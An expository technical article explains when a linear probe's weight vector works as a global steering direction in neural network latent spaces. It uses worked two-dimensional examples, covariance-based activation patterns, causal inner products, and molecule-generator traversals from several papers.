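# Using a linear probe's weight vector as a global steering direction: when it works and where it breaks

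## What a probe's weight vector is and what moving along it guarantees

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers fit to the internal vectors of a trained neural network to find out whether those vectors carry some property, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a photographed face is smiling, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Its weights therefore form a vector of the same length as the vectors it reads. Researchers often use this weight vector as a steering direction, which means they add a multiple of it to the network's internal vector, run the rest of the network on the altered vector, and expect the property to increase in the output.

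Fitting a probe for steering takes little computation and doesn't change the network. But even if the probe predicts a property without error, moving along its weight vector can also change other properties, or have no effect on the output. Most of the reasons are elementary linear algebra, and two-dimensional examples are enough to show them.

### Latent spaces, probes and steering

A neural network converts its input into a series of vectors before it produces an output. Researchers call the space of possible vectors at one point in the network a latent space, and the vector for one input its representation or, in language models, usually its activation. Some generators have an explicit latent space. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a molecule generator with an encoder, which turns a molecule written as a string of symbols into a vector z of 256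 numbers, and a decoder, which turns z back into a string. A language model has no built-in division of this kind, but one can split it at any layer and treat the layers below as the encoder and the layers above as the decoder. Researchers usually take the vector from the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output.

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached linear classifiers to the layers of image networks and trained each one, separately from the network, to predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The class gradually becomes easier to read linearly, although the training objective applies directly only to the final layer. Alain and Bengio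 compared probes to thermometers and made sure that they never influenced the network. Steering uses a probe's weights to change the network's activations, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence that this change will have the intended effect.

Steering by addition comes from work on word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues observed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a male word's vector gives approximately the vector of its female counterpart. Researchers disagreed early on about how widely this holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Later researchers applied the same operation to activations inside neural networks, and *Manifold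 Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) lists examples from 2018 onwards. In language models, Turner and colleagues (2023) used the difference between the activations of two prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over many examples. In each case, the intervention replaces a vector z with z + αv, where α is the steering strength and sets how far z moves along v. When v is the same for every input, it is a global direction.

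Both practices rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent a high-level concept as a direction in latent space. Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase in 2022. Lee and colleagues count 11 papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis without testing it. Their survey distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses lies along a direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, so it offers little assurance that the next property someone wants to steer will lie along a direction.

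Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observed that people meant at least three things by "linear". The first is that a concept corresponds to a one-dimensional subspace, so that "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" point the same way. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others. Anyone who steers with probe weights infers the third claim from the second, and also assumes that the same vector works for both.

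### The affine identity

Write the probe's prediction as ŷ(z) = w·z + b, where w·z is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. Now replace z by z + εw:

ŷ(z + εw) = w·z + b + ε(w·w) = ŷ(z) + ε‖w‖²

Moving by εw from any starting point raises the prediction ŷ by ε‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and moving by −εw lowers it by the same amount. Elabid and colleagues start from this identity when they treat probe weights as global directions. They also note that once the probe is trained, raising its prediction takes no search or repeated gradient calculations, because the gradient of ŷ is w everywhere.

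For a step of fixed length, moving in the direction w/‖w‖ raises the probe's prediction the most. A step δ changes the prediction by w·δ = ‖w‖‖δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ, and this change is largest when θ = 0. The shortest step that raises the prediction by an amount c is therefore cw/‖w‖².

For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is a logistic regression, which passes w·z + b through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The identity then applies to the log-odds, so adding εw to z raises them by ε‖w‖². If ‖w‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, each step raises the log-odds by 2, but the gain in probability depends on the starting point. A first step takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, and a second takes it to 0.98.

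This guarantee covers only the probe's output. The derivation involves neither the property itself nor the decoder, and the identity would hold just as exactly for a probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels. Re-applying the probe to a steered representation therefore doesn't test whether steering changed the property, because the prediction must rise by arithmetic. This is why Elabid and colleagues decode the steered vectors and compute the property on the resulting molecules.

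The identity alone does not single out w, because every step that makes an acute angle with w raises the prediction. In a 256-dimensional space, 255 independent directions leave the prediction unchanged, so adding any combination of them to a step does not alter its effect on the prediction. The only reason to favour w is that it achieves a given increase with the shortest step, and which step is shortest depends on how length is measured.

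### Three assumptions beyond the identity

Let f(z) measure the property in the output when the rest of the network runs from z. Steering along w raises f as predicted, without disturbing much else, only if three further conditions hold.

The property must be close to affine over the range of the step, meaning that equal steps change it by equal amounts. For a smooth f and small ε, f(z + εw) ≈ f(z) + ε∇f(z)·w, but the slope ∇f(z)·w can vary with z and even change sign. This can happen even when the probe has a high R² on its training data. Suppose the property equals t² along some axis t, and the training examples are spread evenly between t = 1 and t = 2. A straight line of slope 3 then fits with an R² of 0.99. For a step from t = 1.5 to t = −1.5, the probe predicts a fall of 9, but the property does not change, because (−1.5)² = 1.5². Small steps near the data would change the property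 roughly as predicted.

For steering to work, the weight vector w must match the direction in which representations shift as the property changes across inputs. The weights that best predict the property can point in a different direction, even when the property is an exactly affine function of the representation. A step along w then raises the probe's output, but it shifts the representation in a way that natural inputs do not and changes other variables too.

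For steering to work, later layers must respond to the change it makes in the representation. A representation can contain information that no later layer uses. Suppose two coordinates carry identical copies of the property and the decoder uses only the second. A probe that puts all its weight on the first predicts the property perfectly, but steering along its weights has no effect on the output. Later layers may also rescale an unusual vector or respond to it in ways they never do on natural inputs.

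When these assumptions hold, a linear description of steering can be accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* cites a 2025 result by Bigelow and colleagues that, for concepts that fit the linear hypothesis, a linear increase in the concept's log-probability describes the effect of steering well. The paper describes the effects of linear steering on other concepts as less clear. Each assumption can fail separately, so a poor traversal (a series of outputs decoded along one direction) does not by itself show which one failed.

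### Weights and activation patterns

Brain imaging researchers have long faced the problem that a classifier can detect a property without its weights showing where that property appears. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns against taking a large weight in a linear classifier trained on brain recordings as a sign that a region takes part in the task. Its simplest example has two measurement channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels equally large weights even though the second contains no signal.

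The same case with numbers shows what happens when the weights become a steering direction. Let every representation have the form

z = y(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

where y is the property and n a nuisance variable, say the length of a text. The first coordinate is then y + n and the second is n. Let y and n vary independently, with variances 1 and 9. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers y exactly, since (y + n) − n = y. It has an R² of 1, and no better probe exists.

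Adding w to a representation gives a point with first coordinate y + n + 1 and second coordinate n − 1. The nuisance value is now n − 1 and the property is y + 2. The probe's prediction has risen by ‖w‖² = 2, as the identity requires, and in this example the property itself has also risen by 2. But the step has lowered n by 1, so a user who wanted to change only y has also shortened the text. A step that changes only y is a multiple of (1, 0), the direction along which y enters the representation.

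Haufe and colleagues call that direction the activation pattern and the weight vector a filter. A filter has two jobs, to amplify the signal and to suppress everything else, and for the sake of suppression it tilts away from the pattern until it is nearly perpendicular to the strongest disturbances. In the example, (1, −1) is exactly perpendicular to the disturbance (1, 1). They prove that one can recover the pattern from the filter with the covariance matrix Σ of the representations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For a single probe the pattern is

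a = Σw / Var(ŷ)

In the example, Σ is [[10, 9], [9, 9]]. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0), the true pattern, and Var(ŷ) is 1.

The covariance Σ matters because the shortest step that raises the prediction by a given amount depends on how length is measured. In ordinary Euclidean length, that step is along the weight vector w. Another option is to measure a step δ by how unusual it is given the spread of the data, so that a move in a direction of wide natural variation counts as short. This is the Mahalanobis distance, and its square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. By this measure, the shortest step is along the activation pattern, Σw. The two directions are parallel exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ, which is guaranteed if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Haufe and colleagues remark that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever even uncorrelated.

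The mismatch can be larger than in the heartbeat case. In another of their examples, two classes differ in the mean of the first channel but not the second, and noise correlates the two channels. The optimal classifier gives the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance recovers a pattern along the first channel only. Neuroscientists still routinely apply this correction, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, and *SwordBench* (2026), a test suite for steering image representations, includes a method that applies it to image networks.

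### The mean difference, and what it picks up

For a yes-or-no property there is a more direct way to the pattern, which needs no probe. Take the average representation of the examples with the property, subtract the average of those without it, and call the result the mean difference, Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out how it relates to the best linear classifier. Let Σ_W be the covariance within the classes and π the share of positive examples. The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, is the direction that separates the classes best relative to their internal spread. The total covariance is Σ_W plus π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by w gives

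Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracketed term is a positive number, so this probe's activation pattern points exactly along the mean difference. The probe's weight vector generally points in a different direction.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates the same geometry for language models. In its toy example, a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not perpendicular, and the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. The weight vector of a logistic regression trained on such data tilts from the truth direction, away from the unrelated feature's direction. This reduces interference from the unrelated feature and so helps separate true statements from false ones. The difference between the two class averages does lie along the truth direction, because the unrelated feature averages out. Marks and Tegmark call a probe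 built on this difference a mass-mean probe. To classify new data from the training distribution, they first multiply the difference by the inverse covariance, which gives Fisher's discriminant, so the direction they use to classify still differs from the one that describes the feature.

The averaging argument holds only if the other feature is independent of the property. If y and n in the two-dimensional example have a covariance of 0.5, a correlation of only one sixth, texts with the property tend to be slightly longer. The probe (1, −1) still recovers y exactly, but the covariance matrix becomes [[11, 9.5], [9.5, 9]]. Multiplying this matrix by the probe gives (1.5, 0.5), the average shift of the representation per unit of y. This shift equals 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1), the true effect of y plus half a unit of n. The mean difference likewise includes the effect of anything besides the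 property that differs between the positive and negative examples. Such a variable is called a confound.

The table compares steps that each raise y by one unit.

| Direction of the step | Step | Change in y | Change in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
| Activation pattern, y and n independent | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern, y and n with covariance 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |

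With these numbers, the probe and the confounded pattern have equally large side effects in opposite directions. Neither is safer in general. The pattern's side effect depends on how well the examples are balanced, and it disappears when they are fully balanced. The probe's side effect comes from the geometry and would remain even then.

Probes can still be affected by confounds. The probe in the example did not use the correlation because the two coordinates determined y completely. If noise obscured y, a longer text would be evidence that y is high, and the best predictor would use the length. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, where a probe for one concept could also pick up the other. Haufe and colleagues caution that their correction finds the pattern of whatever the probe extracts, so if the probe extracts a blend, the correction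 finds the pattern of the blend.

### The weights depend on the coordinates

A probe with weights w = (1, 1) predicts the sum of two coordinates. If the second coordinate is multiplied by 10, as in a change from centimetres to millimetres, the probe needs weights (1, 0.1) to give the same predictions. A step along these new weights adds 1 to the first coordinate and 0.1 to the second, which is 0.01 in the old units. Rescaling has therefore changed the steering direction from (1, 1) to (1, 0.01), almost parallel to the first axis, without changing any prediction.

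The same thing happens in the example with the nuisance variable. Stretching the second axis tenfold changes the step along the probe's weights to (1, −0.01) in the old units, which is nearly the pure pattern. Stretching the first axis instead changes the step to (0.01, −1), which lowers n by about as much as it raises y. The direction of the step therefore depends on the choice of units, even though that choice doesn't affect the probe's accuracy.

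*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) puts this in general form. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, so that h becomes Ah, then a displacement v, such as a mean difference, becomes Av. A probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, so that w·h stays the same. Both are lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into displacements that is consistent under all such changes of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. Any other rule needs extra structure, usually an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles. Adding w directly to z amounts to choosing the Euclidean inner product in whatever coordinates the network happens to use. The activation pattern avoids this arbitrary choice because the covariance matrix changes along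 with the axes. In the first version of the example, the pattern is still (1, 0) after the second axis is stretched tenfold.

Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ before they fit a probe. The resulting weights must be divided by σ to read the original representations, but multiplied by σ to reproduce, on those representations, the step that the weights describe in standardised space. The two vectors differ by a factor of σ² in each coordinate, and a description such as "we steered with the probe direction" fits either.

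One could object that a trained network has one definite set of coordinates and that a steering vector only has to work in those. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular set of trained parameters is a fact about those parameters, but they ask for evidence across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run. In some parts of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the coordinates are arbitrary in a stronger sense. Standard attention compares a query vector with a key vector through their product, so one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys without changing any output. Probe weights at those sites would give different steering directions in networks that compute the same function. This particular freedom does not apply to the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

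The meaning of a steering strength is just as much a matter of convention. Yao and colleagues point out that Rimsky's method normalises vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, while Turner's leaves the vectors at their original length, so the same coefficient produces different displacements. In 2023, Li and colleagues steered towards truthful answers and scaled each step by the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. This makes strengths easier to compare but doesn't establish whether the direction was right.

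### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on meaning. They consider the last step of a language model, which represents the context as a vector λ and each word in its vocabulary as a vector γ, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, does not change the probabilities. Training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it cannot determine which inner product to use.

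"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary each without the other, as with gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". To find such an inner product, the paper assumes that the values of separable concepts are unrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a woman. From this assumption, it derives a family of admissible inner products and uses the simplest, given by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, Cov(γ)⁻¹.

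The inner product converts a reading direction into a steering direction. The average difference between the word vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen", written γ̄, behaves like an ideal probe on λ because it measures the concept without also measuring correlated concepts. The matching steering direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. Like the activation pattern, it is a matrix times a reading vector, but the matrix is computed from the statistics of the vocabulary instead of those of the representations.

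Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. The word pairs for each concept lined up along a common direction, except for the relation of a thing to its part. For the context "Long live the", moving along the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The move raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" about level. This matches the theory's prediction that moving along the gender direction changes gender but not capitalization.

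Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of separable concepts are nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This supports their theory less than it seems to, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. The steering results do not depend on this finding. The theory's restriction to the last layer, which Lee and colleagues stress, matters more in practice because most steering takes place in the middle of the network. Park and colleagues also concede that they have no principle for choosing among their family of inner products.

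*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, calls adding a probe vector to a representation a "type mismatch" and measures the size of a step by how far it shifts the model's output probabilities. By that measure, the smallest step moves the expected word vector (the average of γ under the model's own predictions) along the probe's weights. For a small step, this means moving λ along Cov(γ)⁻¹w, with the covariance now taken under the model's current word probabilities. That covariance varies with context, so the method, called dual steering, uses a local direction instead of a single global one.

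A theorem shows that dual steering disturbs other concepts least if the probe is correct everywhere and the concept separates cleanly from the rest of the output. One experiment steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs in a model that matches captions with images. Simply adding the probe vector made a picture of a cat together with a dog the top result partway through, while dual steering moved the probability straight from cats to dogs. The theorem applies where a vector feeds directly into output probabilities, so it also doesn't cover the middle layers.

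### How the fitting method picks a direction

The data rarely determine a unique w. Language model activations have thousands of coordinates, and there are often fewer labelled examples than that, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels equally well. For example, if two coordinates hold identical copies of a property, every probe with weights (a, 1 − a) predicts it perfectly. The fitting procedure determines which of these probes we get, and that can determine whether steering works. If the decoder reads only the second copy, steering along (0.5, 0.5) works but steering along (1, 0) does nothing.

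Ridge regression, the usual choice for numerical properties, penalises the squared length of w and so favours short weight vectors. For the two copies it gives (0.5, 0.5). Its general solution is (Σ + αI)⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the property, α is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In the first version of the example with the nuisance variable, this is proportional to (9 + α, −9). Without a penalty it is the exact probe (1, −1). At α = 9 it is (2, −1), and moving along it lowers n by a third of a unit for each unit of y, compared with half a unit for the exact probe. As α grows, the direction approaches (1, 0). A heavily penalised probe predicts worse, but in this example steering with it changes n less for each unit of y. Sadeghi and Becker use the corresponding formula for classes to build a continuous family of directions between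 the discriminant and the mean difference.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes logistic regression as maximising the probability of the observed labels. If the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there are many examples, its direction approaches that of the Fisher discriminant. If a flat boundary separates the training examples without error, which is common when coordinates outnumber examples, larger weights always fit better. As the penalty on large weights shrinks, the direction then approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples on either side. A linear support vector machine is designed to find this boundary directly. Only the examples closest to the boundary determine its direction, whereas every example contributes to a mean difference. Because penalties and margins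 both depend on Euclidean length, rescaling an axis changes both the probe these methods return and the effect of a step along its weight vector.

In practice, this choice makes the weight vector unstable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes in sets of five, with each probe in a set trained with a different fifth of the questions left out. The median cosine between the two least similar weight vectors in a set (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though any two of the training sets share most of their questions. For the activation patterns and the mean differences, it was 0.99 in both models, so the paper builds its directions from class means. This stability is useful for anyone who wants a reusable direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is free of confounds,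 because a confound present in every fifth of the data would leave the mean difference just as stable.

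## Chemical properties in a molecule generator

Molecule generators are good for testing global directions because standard software can compute many properties of a decoded molecule from its structure. Elabid and colleagues tested probe directions on a generator trained without property labels. Six properties rose steadily along their probe directions, but others did not, including one with a linear R² of 0.64. Another version of the generator kept returning the same molecule, although linear probes could still predict the properties from its latent vectors.

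### The generator and its strings

The generator is a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both Transformers. The encoder turns a molecule into 256 means and 256 standard deviations, which define a normal distribution. During training, the latent vector z is drawn at random from this distribution, and the decoder has to reconstruct the molecule from z one token at a time. Because the decoder must handle random variation in z, nearby points tend to decode to similar molecules, which makes a traversal worth trying. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and keeping the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal, so if a property ends up along a straight direction, it does so as a by-product.

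Elabid and colleagues used 794,403 molecules, 80% of them for training, written in a text format called SELFIES. Most SELFIES symbols stand for atoms, and special symbols mark branches and rings. Every sequence of these symbols stands for a valid molecule, whereas in the older SMILES text format one misplaced symbol can make a string invalid, for example by opening a ring that never closes. The trained model reproduced about 98% of held-out strings exactly, and all 5,000 molecules generated from random latent vectors were valid. Because SELFIES guarantees validity, even a latent vector far from any training example decodes to a valid molecule, so validity is weak evidence that a steering step was reasonable.

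After freezing the model, they computed 15 properties of each molecule with RDKit, a chemistry library. Several describe size: molecular weight and the numbers of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen), rings, and aromatic rings (flat rings such as benzene). BertzCT measures how complicated the network of bonds is. cLogP estimates how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, and TPSA estimates the surface area of its polar atoms, chiefly oxygen and nitrogen. HBA counts the atoms that can accept a hydrogen bond, and HBD counts the sites that can donate one. FractionCSP3 is the share of carbon atoms with four single bonds, which is high in three-dimensional molecules and low in flat ones.

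Three more properties are counts of rotatable bonds, spiro atoms and bridgehead atoms. The number of rotatable bonds measures flexibility. A spiro atom is the only atom that two rings share, and bridgehead atoms are where the rings of a cage-like structure meet. The last two properties are composite scores. The synthetic-accessibility score estimates how hard a molecule is to make, with higher values for harder molecules, and QED rates how closely a molecule resembles known drugs.

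### Removing what the string statistics predict

Longer strings usually describe larger molecules (the rank correlation between string length and number of heavy atoms is 0.98), so a probe for a chemical property might pick up little more than string length. To test this, Elabid and colleagues measured each string's length, number of branch tokens, number of ring tokens, and token entropy, which is high when a string uses many different tokens about equally often. They fitted a linear model to predict each property from these four statistics, subtracted its predictions from the actual values, and fitted a new probe to the residuals. If the first probe had relied only on the string statistics, the second would have an R² near zero.

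None of the chemical signals disappeared, but R² fell from 0.90 to 0.83 for FractionCSP3, from 0.80 to 0.69 for cLogP, and from 0.98 to 0.66 for heavy atoms. The second figure in each pair is a share of only the variance left after subtracting what the string statistics predict. If those statistics explained 95% of the variation in heavy atoms, a residual R² of 0.66 would concern only the remaining 5%. Whether length is a confound for heavy atoms is also debatable. Most tokens stand for atoms, so a molecule with more heavy atoms needs a longer string, and subtracting what length predicts removes most of the property itself. The term "confound" fits cLogP better, since the four string statistics explain 36% of its variance.

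This correction removes only the linear effects of the four statistics. Even after it, the probe directions align with the directions for string length and the other confounds more closely than random directions do. More importantly for steering, Elabid and colleagues used the residuals only to choose which properties to pursue. The directions in their traversals come from probes fitted to the original property values, so any influence of string length on those probes remains in the steering vector.

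### Decoding along the direction

Elabid and colleagues found each direction by fitting an ordinary linear regression on standardised coordinates, dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original units, and scaling the result to length 1. They did not use ridge regression here because its penalty can rotate the weight vector, but rotation is not always harmful. In the earlier example with a nuisance variable, it reduced the side effect. Their ridge probes also had a higher R² on held-out molecules, by 0.03 on average. This is odd because ordinary regression should hardly overfit with about 635,000 training molecules and only 256 weights, so the two sets of probes may differ in something besides the penalty.

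They then took 50 seed molecules and moved each one along the direction to 100 evenly spaced points from −150 to +150, decoding every point and recomputing the property with RDKit. The decoder is nonlinear and maps many latent vectors to the same molecule, so the measured property can stall or fall while the probe's prediction rises.

The paper proposes three measures of whether a response is monotone:

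- The rank correlation between position along the line and the measured property is 1 if the property always rises, however uneven the increases.
- The slope of a fitted straight line gives the average size of the effect.
- The number of violations counts how often the property falls from one point to the next, which exposes small dips that barely affect the other two measures.

The published results are curves showing the median over the 50 seeds, with a band for the middle half. They do not include values of the three measures for each property. The table shows these outcomes alongside the probes' accuracy. "Residual" means the property minus what the string statistics predict, and the nonlinear probe is a small neural network fitted to the same latent vectors.

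| Property | Linear R² | Linear R², residual | Nonlinear R² | Decoded traversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FractionCSP3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 | rises steadily |
| TPSA | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 | rises steadily |
| HBA | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.93 | rises steadily |
| cLogP | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.93 | rises steadily |
| Heavy atoms | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.00 | rises steadily |
| BertzCT | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 | rises steadily |
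| Molecular weight | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.99 | not among the clearest |
| Rings | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.99 | less regular |
| Aromatic rings | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.96 | less regular |
| Synthetic accessibility | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.81 | unstable |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.91 | none reported |
| HBD | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | none reported |
| QED | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.80 | none reported |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.79 | none reported |
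| Spiro atoms | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.63 | none reported |

Some of the six steady properties have overlapping probe directions, so they don't count as six independent successes. The directions for TPSA and HBA have a cosine of 0.82, so a step along the HBA direction raises the TPSA probe's prediction 82% as much as an equally long step along TPSA's own direction. For heavy atoms and BertzCT the cosine is 0.89. These overlaps make chemical sense, because oxygen and nitrogen atoms add to both TPSA and HBA, and larger molecules have more complicated networks of bonds. Someone who wants more polar surface should expect more hydrogen-bond acceptors too, and perhaps a larger molecule. The published curves show only the target property, but recomputing the number of heavy atoms along the TPSA traversal would show how much of the effect comes from larger molecules.

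Elabid and colleagues take the success of heavy atoms and BertzCT, despite their strong confounding, as a sign that the latent space encodes more than string length. The heavy-atom traversal can't show this, because a direction that encoded only string length would also make the decoder write longer strings, which contain more atoms. The evidence is stronger for BertzCT, whose direction also has a cosine of 0.86 with the aromatic-ring direction.

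The synthetic-accessibility score behaved differently. Molecules close to the seed stayed relatively easy to make, and molecules far from it became harder. A result from another molecule generator suggests why. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows*, found that many properties correlate with the length of the latent vector, and that this score in particular rises along a random direction. For a seed z₀ and a unit direction u, the squared length after a step t is

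‖z₀ + tu‖² = ‖z₀‖² + 2t(z₀·u) + t²

The t² term dominates for large steps of either sign, so the vector gets longer at both ends of a long traversal. A property that increases with this length will rise at both ends, whichever direction the probe gives. If the same dependence holds in the model of Elabid and colleagues, no global direction can steer the score over a long traversal, although a short step might still work.

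### When the decoder does not respond

Elabid and colleagues also trained two simpler versions of the generator, whose decoders produce all tokens at once. The version with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, reconstructed strings best of the three, getting 99.8% exactly right, and had a linear R² of 0.78 for FractionCSP3. But in its traversals, the decoder returned the same molecule over a wide range of steps, and when the property did change, it often jumped. The probe direction also did not clearly do better than random directions or the directions for the string statistics.

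In the other simple version, which uses standard attention, properties did respond, but HBA rose and then fell, and FractionCSP3 quickly reached a ceiling. The linear R² for HBA was 0.76, compared with 0.80 in the main model, where HBA rose steadily. No one would have expected such different traversals from so small a difference in probe accuracy. The three versions differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not show which part of the design makes a direction usable.

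Decoders can be insensitive to other kinds of change too. The 2025 paper *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* studied SMI-TED, a language model for molecules whose embeddings have 768 numbers. Ablating a single number never produced a different valid molecule, and it produced invalid strings for only 14 of the 768. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few learned features. For 749 of its 2,501 active features, intervening produced new valid molecules. The decoder therefore responds to some directions, but a new molecule does not necessarily have more of a chosen property.

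### What a rising median leaves open

Predicting how far a given step will move a property requires the property to be close to affine. A monotone median does not establish this, because a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again is also monotone. FractionCSP3 cannot be affine over the whole sweep for every seed, because it cannot exceed 1. An affine property would rise by the same amount from any starting value, but a molecule that starts at 0.8 has less room to rise than one that starts at 0.3.

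The median also doesn't show that every seed responds. Suppose all 50 seeds start at the same value, then 26 rise by one unit per step and the other 24 fall by one unit per step. The median rises by one unit per step, but the lower edge of the band for the middle half falls, which would reveal the split. If 38 seeds rise and 12 fall, however, the median and both edges of the band rise together, even though almost a quarter of the molecules move the wrong way. Applying the three monotonicity measures to each seed separately would reveal this, and the spread of the slopes would also show how far the property is from affine.

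Earlier work does count molecule by molecule. In *ChemSpacE*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) steered existing molecule generators with a linear classifier, for instance one that separates drug-like molecules from the rest. They assumed that the normal vector of the classifier's boundary controls the property. This vector is the classifier's weight vector, so the method is the same but with a yes-or-no label.

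Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random molecules and six properties, using a support vector machine as the classifier. They counted a ten-step path as a strict success if the property never got worse, the similarity to the starting molecule never increased, and the path contained at least three different molecules. On average, 6.2% of paths passed. When they relaxed the criteria to allow setbacks of up to 5% of the property's range and small increases in similarity, 22.8% passed. These rates are not directly comparable with a median curve, since a path can fail on similarity alone, but they do show that a direction meant to work for all molecules may produce a smooth path for only a few of them.

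The same experiments include random directions as a control, and these sometimes did about as well as the classifier's direction. One of the six properties was penalised logP, a variant of cLogP with deductions for difficult synthesis and large rings. Moving along a single, randomly chosen coordinate gave 6.0% strict successes for this property, against 5.2% for the classifier's direction. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues took 800 molecules with very low penalised logP, moved each for up to 1,000 steps and kept the best result. A random direction improved the score by 11.8 on average and the classifier's direction by 12.1. When the result had to stay reasonably similar to the original molecule, the improvements were 5.0 for the random direction and 7.5 for the classifier's. The labels therefore helped mainly with controlled changes, since almost any long move was enough to change this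 property by a large amount.

### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

Elabid and colleagues use nonlinear probes to diagnose which properties a global direction can steer. If a neural network predicts a property much better than a linear probe does from the same vectors, the vectors contain the information but a weighted sum cannot capture it. The gap in R² between the two probes is 0.02 to 0.14 for the six steady properties, 0.34 for QED, 0.54 for spiro atoms and 0.63 for bridgehead atoms. They conclude that properties with large gaps have no stable global axis and may need local directions.

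The idea is reasonable, but their traversals leave out the five properties with the largest gaps, so nobody has confirmed that the global directions for those properties fail. Among the properties with reported traversals, the gap does not separate successes from failures well. The number of rings has a smaller gap than TPSA (0.05 versus 0.14), but its traversal is less regular. Elabid and colleagues attribute this to rings being discrete. HBA and the number of heavy atoms are also whole numbers, though a ring is harder to add than an atom because it takes several tokens at once. The traversal for the synthetic-accessibility score failed, although its gap of 0.17 is barely larger than TPSA's.

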